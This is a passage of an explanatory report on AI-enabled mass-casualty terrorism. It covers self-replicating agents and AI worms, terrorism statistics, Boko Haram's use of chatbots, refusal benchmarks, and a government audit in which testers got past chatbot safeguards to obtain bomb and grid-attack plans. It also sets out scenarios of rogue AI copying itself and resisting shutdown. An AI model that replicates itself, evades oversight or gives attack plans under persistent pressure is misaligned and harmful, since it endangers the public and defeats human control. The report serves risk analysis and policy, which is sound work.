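# Large-Scale Terrorist Attacks Enabled by AI, and How Self-Copying Systems Could Multiply the Harm

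## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

Since about 2023, AI safety researchers have discussed, mostly in separate pieces, a scenario in which terrorists, or AI systems that no one controls, use self-copying AI agents to cause far more harm than a small group otherwise could. A small group has few people, and fewer still with the skills a complicated attack requires. But AI systems are software, so anyone with one capable system and enough computers can run a thousand copies. If each copy does part of an expert's work, a handful of people might attempt what once took a large organisation. In the most alarming variant, the copies spread from one computer to the next by themselves, and anyone trying to stop them has to find every one.

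Both halves of this reasoning have respectable sources. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI removes old bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what used to take teams of experts. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) asks what risks would follow if someone could copy a model with a human expert's abilities and run it at scale. The scenario depends on several more assumptions to get from these ideas to a massacre.

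### Terrorism, threat models and uplift

UN member states have no common definition of terrorism, as the Counter Extremism Project, a policy organisation, points out. People who count attacks still need a definition, and the most widely used count is the Global Terrorism Database. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* gives the database's definition as the threat or use of violence by a non-state actor to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through intimidation or coercion. START, the University of Maryland centre that runs the database, reports nearly the same wording for the records of 1970 to 1997, which a private security firm gathered to assess risks for American businesses.

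Two of START's criteria matter here. One excludes attacks carried out only for profit, such as those by an ordinary ransomware gang. The other requires that a planner or decision-maker meant to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims, though not everyone who took part must have shared that aim. An attack is therefore still terrorism when software carries out most of it, as long as a person with such a purpose planned it. An attack by an AI system that nobody directs fits the definition poorly, but the scenario includes it because the harm could be just as large.

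A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure many people. There is no agreed minimum number, and studies use different ones.

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what assumptions. Karnofsky thinks a threat model should justify costly precautions only if the AI capability adds a risk beyond those society already faces and the possible damage is very high. His rough threshold is either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

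Researchers use the term "uplift" for the risk an AI adds, meaning the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with the tools already available without the AI. A model's answer may look frightening, but if any library explains the same thing equally well, the uplift may still be close to zero.

### Models, agents and copies

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and its weights are the numbers inside it that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The weights are also portable. One capable model used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had weights of about 119 gigabytes, which fit on a cheap external drive.

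Some developers keep their weights secret and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds in its glossary that anyone can modify these models without restriction. Releasing the weights weakens the model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests or keep it from completing them. A company that runs its own model can monitor customers' requests and close accounts, but it can't do either when other people run the model on their own machines. Air and colleagues note that further training can also remove the refusals.

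A model by itself only produces output. To act, it needs a harness (often called scaffolding), the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model and its harness together make an AI agent, a system that can carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, gives examples of what agents can do: create files, take actions on the web and delegate work to other agents.

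As that last example shows, the word "copy" is ambiguous. One computer with one set of weights can run many agents at once, each on its own task, much as one web server answers many visitors. These are copies in a loose sense, and they all stop when someone switches the machine off. Self-replication is stricter because it requires an AI system to set up a working, independent copy of itself on another machine. Air and colleagues say the copy must include the weights, the harness and the prompt (the written instructions that set the agent going), and must run once it arrives.

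They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do if it tries, from propensity, which is how likely it is to try. An experimenter who tells an agent to replicate learns about its capability but almost nothing about its propensity.

### Where the idea of self-replicating AI as a threat comes from

Self-copying programs are much older than modern AI. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, trace the version that AI safety researchers discuss to ARC Evals in July 2023. ARC Evals, now called METR, is a non-profit group that tests AI models. In the group's research paper that December, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a system's abilities to acquire resources, copy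 itself and adjust to new obstacles outside the laboratory. They broke ARA into 12 tasks that they could test one by one. The definition does not require that a system first escape from its developer, and it covers systems that people direct towards harm as well as those that act against everybody's wishes.

In the post *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an ARC Evals researcher, writing in a personal capacity, tried to define the threshold at which a self-copying AI system becomes dangerous. The hypothetical system runs in an unmonitored data centre and has internet access, its own weights and harness, and a little money. It crosses the threshold if it can earn more than it costs to run, buy more computing power with the surplus, install itself there, and cope with problems such as the closure of a website it relied on. The post lists bioweapons design among the skills such a system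 might go on to improve.

The threshold relies on some lenient simplifications, which the researcher states openly in the post. The system only has to go from one copy to a few, and the researcher assumes that the same process then scales to many. It also only has to be plausibly resilient to attempts to shut it down. These simplifications are sensible for a laboratory test, which cannot release software into the world. But they leave out the hard part of the terrorism scenario, because extra harm on a large scale requires many copies that survive while people try to find them and shut them down.

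Since then, ARA has served mainly as a warning sign for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues list it among seven relevant capabilities, along with deception and evading oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI both included it in their safety policies and later gave it less weight. Karnofsky's main list of six capabilities that should trigger precautions has two entries for chemical and biological weapons but no separate entry for replication.

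### Three versions of the scenario

People often run together three different stories under the heading of self-replicating AI and terrorism.

In the simplest version, terrorists run many ordinary copies of an AI model on rented or stolen computers. They start every copy themselves, as a company does when it puts a hundred agents to work, so no self-replication is needed. The attackers must intend mass harm and have either an open-weight model or an account with a provider whose safeguards fail. They also need money or stolen access, though perhaps not much money. Air and colleagues estimate that hardware able to run one of the smaller models they tested rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

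In another version, a terrorist releases an AI worm, which is malware that spreads from machine to machine and uses an AI model to decide how. Self-propagating malware is already common, but AI would let it find weaknesses in unfamiliar systems and adjust when defenders respond. The model doesn't have to tend to spread on its own, because a person has instructed it to. The worm does need computers that are open to attack and, if it carries its own model, powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A worm could instead use a model on one central server, but then only the malware would replicate, and shutting down that server would disarm it.

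The remaining version starts with a rogue AI, a system acting outside the control of any person or organisation. It spreads, and then either attacks or helps people who attack. If it attacks by itself, the scenario needs no terrorist, but it does need the AI to have a propensity to cause harm, which the other two versions do not. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control in general requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Air and colleagues add some practical barriers, since a rogue system built on a company's most advanced model would have to get its own weights out or recreate them, and might then need specialised hardware to run.

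| Assumption | Ordinary copies | AI worm | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who intend mass harm | Needed | Needed | Needed only if the AI works through them |
| A harmful propensity in the AI itself | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Self-replication | Not needed | Needed, if the worm carries its own model | Needed |
| Breaking into other people's computers | Not needed if the attackers rent | Needed | Not needed if the AI can earn money and rent |
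| Survival against people trying to shut it down | Until the attack | While it spreads | For as long as it acts |

In Grey and Segerie's terms, the first two columns are misuse, where people deliberately use AI for harm, and the last is misalignment, where the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. These categories can overlap, since a terrorist who releases a worm and can no longer recall it has produced a rogue AI, whatever the original plan was. The versions still need separate evidence. A successful replication test supports the worm version but is nearly irrelevant to ordinary copies. For the rogue version, it shows that an AI can copy itself, but not whether it would tend to do so.

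### The chain, and what copying could change

All three versions can be laid out as one chain of conditions:

1. Someone, or in the rogue version some system, intends mass harm.
2. The attacker obtains a capable AI system.
3. The system really helps, compared with what the attacker could do without it.
4. Copies come into being and keep running.
5. The additional copies add harm beyond what one system would have added.
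6. Defences fail.

The fifth condition matters because a thousand copies that are all held up by a shortage of the same ingredient, or that all give the same bad advice, add little to what one copy could do. Because copies of one model are alike, a single patch, refusal or factual error can also make them all fail together.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For attacks, that combination can be written as a product:

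expected harm per year = would-be attackers × chance that each makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 would-be attackers each have a 1% chance of making an attempt in a given year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success kills 50 people. The expected toll is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 50, or 50 deaths a year.

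Copying most directly affects the last two factors. Many agents can work through more options than a single agent can, which may raise the chance of success, and they can run several operations at once, which may raise the harm. Copying might also raise the chance of an attempt if people who would have given up come to think they could carry out an attack, though a single good assistant could have the same effect. Copying does not change the number of would-be attackers as long as the attackers are people. Only a rogue system that spreads could add to that number, and counting each of its copies as a separate attacker would overstate the increase because the copies would share the same flaws.

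The formula also helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of copying. Suppose that one AI assistant raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, and that 999 more copies raise it to 22%. Expected deaths rise from 50 to 100 with the first assistant and to 110 with the copies, so copying accounts for 10 of the 60 added deaths. Suppose instead that the extra copies leave the chance at 20% but let each successful attacker strike ten places instead of one. Expected deaths then rise from 100 to 1,000, and copying accounts for 900 of the 950 added deaths. Which case is more realistic depends on the kind of attack.

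Suppose someone intends mass harm, and each of the other five conditions in the chain has a 50% chance of being met. If those five conditions are independent, the chance that all of them are met is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 1 in 32, which is about 3%.

Multiplying the five probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they probably are not. Suppose they all depend on whether a very capable model with no working safeguards becomes freely available, and there is a 50% chance that it does. If each condition has a 90% probability when the model is available and 10% when it is not, each still has a 50% probability overall. But the chance that all five hold is now half of 0.9 to the fifth power, plus a negligible amount, or about 30%. That is nearly ten times the 3% that multiplying the five 50% estimates gives.

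Dependence between the conditions can also lower the figure below 3%. Air and colleagues point out that replicating agents leave traces, such as large file transfers, network scanning and unusual activity on graphics processors, so more successful copying gives defenders more to notice. A sounder method is to estimate the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, separately for each version. With ordinary copies, for instance, the fourth condition requires little more than money and a provider that does not object.

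It also matters whose chance of success the 3% describes. If it applies to one determined attacker, and there are a hundred such attackers whose outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. Real attackers would face many of the same defences and use the same few models, so their outcomes would be correlated and the true figure would be lower. It would still depend heavily on how many people want to kill on this scale and how often they try.

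## Who attempts mass-casualty attacks, and how terrorists use AI now

Records of attacks since 1968 give a rough idea of how often terrorists kill on a large scale, but nobody can count the people who would like to kill thousands of strangers.

### How deadly terrorist attacks usually are

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed a database of 28,445 attacks worldwide between 1968 and mid-2006. About two-thirds had no recorded deaths. The 9,101 deadly attacks killed 4.35 people on average, and only 547 killed 12 or more. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which the database lists separately from the one on Washington that day, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all recorded deaths.

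Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that values far above the average are rare, but much less rare than in a normal distribution, such as that of human height. If deaths per attack had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the New York attack would have been 87 standard deviations above the average, which in practice would never happen.

Clauset and colleagues found that the deadliest attacks instead fit a power law, in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^−α. The larger the exponent α, the faster frequency falls as deaths increase. They estimated α at 2.38 for attacks with at least 12 deaths. With that exponent, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer (10 to the power α − 1). The middle column below applies this rule to the 547 attacks, and the last column does the same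 with a slightly lower exponent of 2.2.

| Deaths in the attack | Expected number of attacks, α = 2.38 | Expected number of attacks, α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 547 | 547 |
| 120 or more | 23 | 35 |
| 1,200 or more | 1 | 2 |
| 2,749 or more | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With a distribution like this, forecasters can't treat the worst attack so far as a ceiling. They also can't learn much from a quiet decade, because one attack can kill more people than years of ordinary ones. For exponents between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so averages settle very slowly. As the last column shows, a slightly lower exponent raises the expected number of attacks with 120 or more deaths by about half, but nearly triples the expected number at least as deadly as the attack on New York.

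Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack the size of 11 September between 1968 and 2007. They removed 11 September from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks in that period, fitted several curves to the largest of the rest, and repeated this on many random resamples of the data. The range is wide partly because their tests could not distinguish a power law from two other curves that fall off differently. For the following decade, they tried three scenarios for the future of terrorism and got a probability not significantly different from the historical one.

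In an *Editorial* (2013), Paddock reports other statisticians' doubts about how to model such rare events and about whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Attacks aren't fully independent, since one group may plan several, and Clauset and colleagues had already called the assumption an idealisation. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the pattern holds when researchers separate attacks by weapon or by the wealth of the target country, but not when they separate them by region or tactic.

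*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published reply, criticises predictions of rare events that use only previous history. This objection is the most damaging one for AI, because the record up to 2007 contains no attack in which software did an expert's work. If AI changes how attackers operate, the exponent could change too. It already differs between settings. Counting injuries as well as deaths, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.02 in industrialised countries and 2.51 elsewhere. The lower exponent means that a larger share of attacks in industrialised countries were very large, although there were fewer attacks overall. They thought technology might be part of the reason but that political factors must matter too, since eight of the 30 industrialised countries suffered 84% of those countries' attacks. The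 historical figure is best read as a baseline for a world without capable AI.

### Why most groups limit their killing

Most terrorist groups kill to change what other people do, and beyond some point more deaths don't help them do that. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for CSIS, a Washington think tank, says that even groups that try to kill many civilians usually want a symbolic, political or strategic effect. They also have to consider their supporters. Islamic State revels in cruelty, but it would not want to kill large numbers of its own sympathisers, which an epidemic could do because it can't be aimed at particular people.

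A failed operation can also expose a group's network, deprive it of a safe haven or provoke state retaliation, so leaders prefer methods they know will work. If a group already has a reliable way to frighten a government, it has little reason to spend years on an exotic method that may never work. Over 80% of attacks in the last decade used guns or a few types of bomb, according to CSIS.

None of this restrains people who want everyone dead. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) describe three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to that aim. The first is that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow. The second is a radical environmentalism that treats humanity as a disease of the planet. The third is an extreme version of the view that ethics should minimise suffering, on which ending all human life would be kind. Real groups have held the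 first two. One of them, RISE, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no group that has adopted the third as a programme.

Individuals are harder to rule out. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's roughly 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private philosophy. The FBI now has a category, "nihilistic violent extremists", for people driven mainly by hatred of society, and CSIS notes that many of them want mass casualties and have no supporters to alienate. Such people are mostly alone, which has protected everyone else, because killing on an enormous scale has so far required a group of people who share the same very unusual wish.

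### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that had the desire, the people and the money to attempt a mass-casualty attack. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum must bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman recount that it even looked for a device for causing earthquakes.

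Aum Shinrikyo was richer than most terrorist groups have ever been. In 1995, US Senate investigators put its assets at around $1 billion, although estimates vary widely. It had roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, including trained scientists and engineers, and it owned companies and land where they could work in secret.

On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. An earlier sarin attack, in Matsumoto in 1994, had killed eight. The cult's biological programme killed nobody, and the anthrax strain it tried to spread over part of Tokyo in 1993 was harmless. Other groups were no more successful with these weapons. Clauset and colleagues count only 19 chemical or biological attacks with any casualties between 1968 and 2006. The Tokyo attack accounts for nearly all the casualties,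 though they consider the figure recorded for it too high. The other 18 attacks averaged about 11 dead or injured each.

Aum achieved little for the large amount of money it spent. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a study published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in 2011 and revised in 2012. They found that Aum lacked hands-on experience, had repeated accidents and had particular trouble spreading what it made. Asahara's authority got the programmes started and funded, but it also distorted them, because the people in charge owed their positions to devotion and had good reason not to report failure. Aum rushed the subway attack to disrupt a police raid that its leaders expected within days.

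Danzig and colleagues were not confident that mass-casualty weapons are beyond terrorist groups. They judged Aum's chemical programme more capable than the subway attack suggests, and compared the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. How much AI could help such a group depends on which of Aum's failures better advice could have repaired. A patient expert adviser might have caught some of the scientific mistakes, but would have done much less about the haste before the raid or a leader who did not want to hear that something had failed. A single cult is also too little evidence to show how often groups with this aim and these resources appear.

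### Whether a few people could destroy humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask what it would take for terrorists to cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, and they distinguish three routes. Terrorists could cause the catastrophe themselves, either by attacking directly or by tricking states into a nuclear war. They could stop the world from preventing some other catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid. Or they could raise the danger unintentionally, for instance if a government responded to an ordinary attack by rushing out a powerful AI system with its safeguards removed.

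For each route, they compare how extreme a motive and how much capability attackers need, and how far success depends on circumstances outside the attackers' control. A direct attack needs extraordinary capability. Sabotage may need only modest skill, but it works only if a catastrophe is already coming and there is no time to repair the damage. Of the existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use on their own, they think only biological ones could threaten the human species, because organisms copy themselves and contagious ones also spread on their own. Even with biological weapons, natural barriers and the human response make success difficult. Overall, they judge the likelihood to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but add that future technology, including AI, may lower the barriers considerably.

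In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the possibility that the barriers fall. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. To show that humanity may just have been lucky so far, he imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. States can control nuclear weapons partly because the necessary materials are very hard to make, and nobody knew in advance that they would be.

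He also assumes that every large population contains an "apocalyptic residual", a small number of people who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Deterrence does not work on them. If a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use, and governments cannot reliably stop individuals from using it, devastation becomes extremely likely even though almost everybody is decent. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

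Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 million belongs to the residual, or 800 people worldwide, and that 1% of them attempt an attack each year. That makes eight attempts a year. If each attempt needs a secret laboratory and a loyal scientific staff, nearly all of them fail, and the world may never notice. If the technology were so easy to use that most attempts succeeded, the same number of murderous people would cause several catastrophes a year.

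Bostrom's conclusion depends on the assumption that such a technology will exist, though he does not claim that one already does. An invention could make one stage of an attack easy and leave the others as hard as before. It could also help defenders. Still, Bostrom gives a reason not to be reassured by the rarity of extreme motives, which protects people only while destruction remains difficult. His possible remedies, much more effective policing and stronger global governance, also carry risks. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that fear of terrorism could help bring about a totalitarian state.

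### What secrecy costs a group

Much of the difficulty terrorist groups now face comes from managing their own members rather than from weapons. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro treats this as an ordinary management problem made harder by the need for secrecy. Leaders want a certain amount of violence against certain targets, but the people they send out may want more, or may pocket the money. A company would deal with this through reports, accounts and supervision, but in a terrorist group these create messages that police can intercept and documents they can seize. Leaders who avoid keeping records are safer from the police but lose control over what their followers do. Some groups have kept records anyway, as al-Qaeda in Iraq did with its expenses.

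Broekaert and Clarke's study of AI and Islamic State, *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, points out that staying hidden also takes time away from planning. It suggests that chatbots could ease this trade-off by taking over routine tasks and giving advice that once required contact with another member.

Each additional person also increases the risk of exposure. If every participant has a 5% chance of talking, getting caught or turning informer before the attack, a plot with three people stays secret about 86% of the time, compared with 36% for 20 people and 8% for 50. The 5% figure is made up, and real participants influence one another, but the example illustrates why large conspiracies are fragile. Recruiting a specialist is especially risky because the group has to reveal some of its plans to a person who may refuse. Software that did the specialist's job would let the group avoid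 that risk.

Skills are also hard to keep. Broekaert and Clarke separate knowledge that fits in a manual from knowledge people gain only through practice. Islamic State became very good at building vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria by trial and error. The quality of the bombs fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, largely because so many of the group's engineers had been killed. AI might preserve some of this knowledge, since a chatbot account remains after its user dies, but it is far less clear whether AI can pass on the practical part.

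### How terrorists use AI now

The most detailed evidence comes from north-eastern Nigeria, where in summer 2025 and early 2026 the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The interviewees said both factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the uses they described included identifying captured military hardware, repairing weapons, improving explosives, adjusting tactics during operations and reviewing attacks afterwards.

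The factions used chatbots systematically. From 2023, foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders at the camps of the faction aligned with the group, and one session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up special units that managed accounts and subscriptions, put questions to the chatbots and passed the answers down. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users tried ways around the refusal, asked the foreign trainers or switched accounts. The leaders faced Shapiro's dilemma, because keeping control of a valuable tool meant having laptops, payments and accounts that an investigator might trace.

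One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60. With AI's help, he said, it had learned that 20 were sometimes enough. Others described more powerful explosives. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," another told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

These accounts are good evidence that the group used AI and valued it, but weak evidence of how much it helped. Juelich did not measure the improvement, and she does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Her interviewees were relying on memory, and the foreign trainers may have brought useful skills besides chatbot techniques. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so most of what they described involved models far weaker than today's,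 with older safeguards. Some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons, but according to HSToday the group's use of AI has remained conventional.

Islamic State's use of AI began with its supporters. Broekaert and Clarke first saw them using it for propaganda images around 2023. In August 2023 an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the massacre at Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader, which started an argument over whether the technology was religiously acceptable. In later videos supporters blurred the newsreader's face. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the declaration as a mistake. The magazine's practical advice was weak and included a suggestion to ask chatbots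 for ideas for a modest-fashion business.

Broekaert and Clarke worry more about supporters' private discussions. On one of the group's own servers, users talked about getting AI help with explosives, cyberattacks and code for armed drones, though these were mostly ideas rather than finished work. By April 2026, some were recommending open-weight models run on their own computers, because then no company could report their questions to the police.

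Individual attackers and plotters leave better records because investigators can often read their chats. In April 2025, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old in Vienna whose ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but they found no imminent plot. CSIS cites Indian investigators who allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. DW reported that a 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025.

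Documented plots involving AI rose significantly in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). The rise is hard to interpret because, as chatbots become ordinary tools, more plotters will consult them even if the answers make no difference, just as nearly all plotters now carry phones. The count also excludes anyone who used a local model and kept quiet. To find out whether AI makes an attacker more dangerous, researchers have to compare people with and without it.

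### Whether past caution is a good guide

CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists have tended to adopt technology that is already cheap, common and reliable rather than invent their own. They will probably do the same with AI, using it mainly for propaganda, fraud, recruitment and planning. Inexperienced attackers still panic, make mistakes and run into logistical trouble, and a chatbot cannot supply trust or nerve. In this view, AI will probably make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, while also helping police and intelligence agencies.

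History supports this view, but the reason behind it partly weakens it as a forecast. If groups avoid new methods because experiments are expensive and failure can be fatal, they should become bolder when experiments get cheaper and expert advice costs a monthly subscription. Boko Haram seems to have done so. Juelich argues that analysts had badly underestimated how far and how fast terrorist groups were adopting AI. Broekaert and Clarke, who are sceptical of catastrophic predictions, describe a typical sequence in which terrorists first fumble with a technology, then refine it, and then suddenly get good at it. Early failures are therefore weak evidence of how well terrorists will eventually use a technology.

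Groups hold back partly because new methods take a lot of resources and partly because unlimited killing would defeat their own purposes. Separating these reasons narrows the disagreement, because AI can make new methods easier to adopt without changing what a group wants to achieve. Boko Haram adopted chatbots quickly and used them to fight the same war more efficiently, which is roughly what the gradual view predicts for any group with territory, supporters and political aims.

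Apocalyptic cults and solitary nihilists were kept from mass-casualty attacks mostly by cost and difficulty. A forecast about typical groups can be right and still miss them. Deaths from terrorism are heavy-tailed, so a single attack by one of these outliers can kill more people than thousands of ordinary attacks.

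## How much one AI system helps one attacker

Few people want to kill on an enormous scale, and the difficulty of doing so has stopped nearly all of them so far. AI makes these people more dangerous only if it makes such attacks easier, and researchers need to know how much one system helps before they can estimate the effect of many copies.

### How researchers measure uplift

Measuring uplift means comparing how often people succeed at a task with and without an AI model. If 12% succeed with the model and 10% succeed with only a search engine, the uplift is 2 percentage points, or a factor of 1.2.

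The easiest test is to put expert questions to a model, but it doesn't make this comparison. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such a score shows how well a model answers expert questions, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to carry out a correct one.

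In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker and try to get a harmful plan out of the model. This tests the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge, and experts can judge whether the plan would work. But the testers may be much better at prompting chatbots than a typical attacker. And unless a second team does the same task without AI, nobody knows how good a plan the testers would have produced without the model.

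Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. These trials are slow, so the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers also have to substitute harmless tasks for the dangerous one, and volunteers have less reason to persist than a real attacker.

### What chatbots do when someone asks for help with an attack

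Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has built a benchmark specifically for terrorist misuse. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives the results of the pilot, published in July, in which the group graded almost 2,500 answers from 27 leading models to single requests with no follow-up. Around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

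The group then ran a larger test of more than 130 models, using hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is strict, because a model that gives such an answer to one request in 200, at random, would fail a test containing 200 requests of this kind about 63% of the time.

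The 60% figure also depends on which models the group chose. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that every model whose safeguards had been deliberately removed failed, so testing more of those models would have produced a higher figure. An attacker can choose which model to use, so the share that fails matters less to him than whether any capable model will help. The benchmark mostly measures willingness, and some of the failing models may know too little to provide much uplift.

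The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, ran a smaller but more realistic test. In spring 2026, its staff covertly tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that two of the platforms produced information for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Staff needed less than 12 hours with each platform.

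All four platforms refused, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the auditors got past the safeguards every time with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

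FedScoop also reports that GAO and one of the companies discussed more than 300 of the auditors' prompts. The company said its model had refused a third of them, steered another third towards something less harmful, and given harmless answers to the rest. The auditors still got what they wanted. A safeguard that works on most requests can fail against a person who keeps asking, at least if the company doesn't permanently close the account.

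All four developers told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, and Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. The audit tested each model only once, and the tasks differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them.

GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new, but the platforms put together in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. This is a real form of uplift, though the size of the time saving is the auditors' estimate because they had no comparison group working without AI. The audit also ended at the planning stage, and a real attacker would still have to buy the materials, build the device and keep the plot secret. It does show that, in spring 2026, safeguards on the best-known products could not be relied on to stop someone persistent.

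None of these tests measures how a chatbot may affect a person's will to act. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes seven instances in which Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, encouraged violence. Such encouragement could lead to more attempts even if it made no attempt more likely to succeed.

### Whether developers neglect guns and bombs

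All four of GAO's plans involved ordinary weapons, but AI developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The defence analyst Ryan Brobst argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that this focus is a mistake. Leading AI companies hire specialists in these weapons, repeatedly discuss the weapons in their risk reports and fund outside work on them. Brobst sees much less effort on guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people every year.

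Brobst points out that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that better information can help with both. Attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015 and 130 in Paris the same year. He attributes most of the difference in deaths to knowledge, planning and logistics. Police described the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

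The benchmark partly supports him. Models in the pilot refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms. Tech Against Terrorism also lists more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but some of the attackers would have killed without a chatbot.

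Brobst's comparison between San Bernardino and Paris probably overstates what information alone can do. The Paris attackers were a large team with an organisation behind them, and a chatbot can't supply accomplices. But he is probably right about which attacks AI will contribute to most often. The case for concentrating on biology depends on severity. Unlike a bomb, a contagious disease can go on killing people the attacker never came near, so one successful attack could do more harm than decades of ordinary terrorism.

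### Controlled trials in biology

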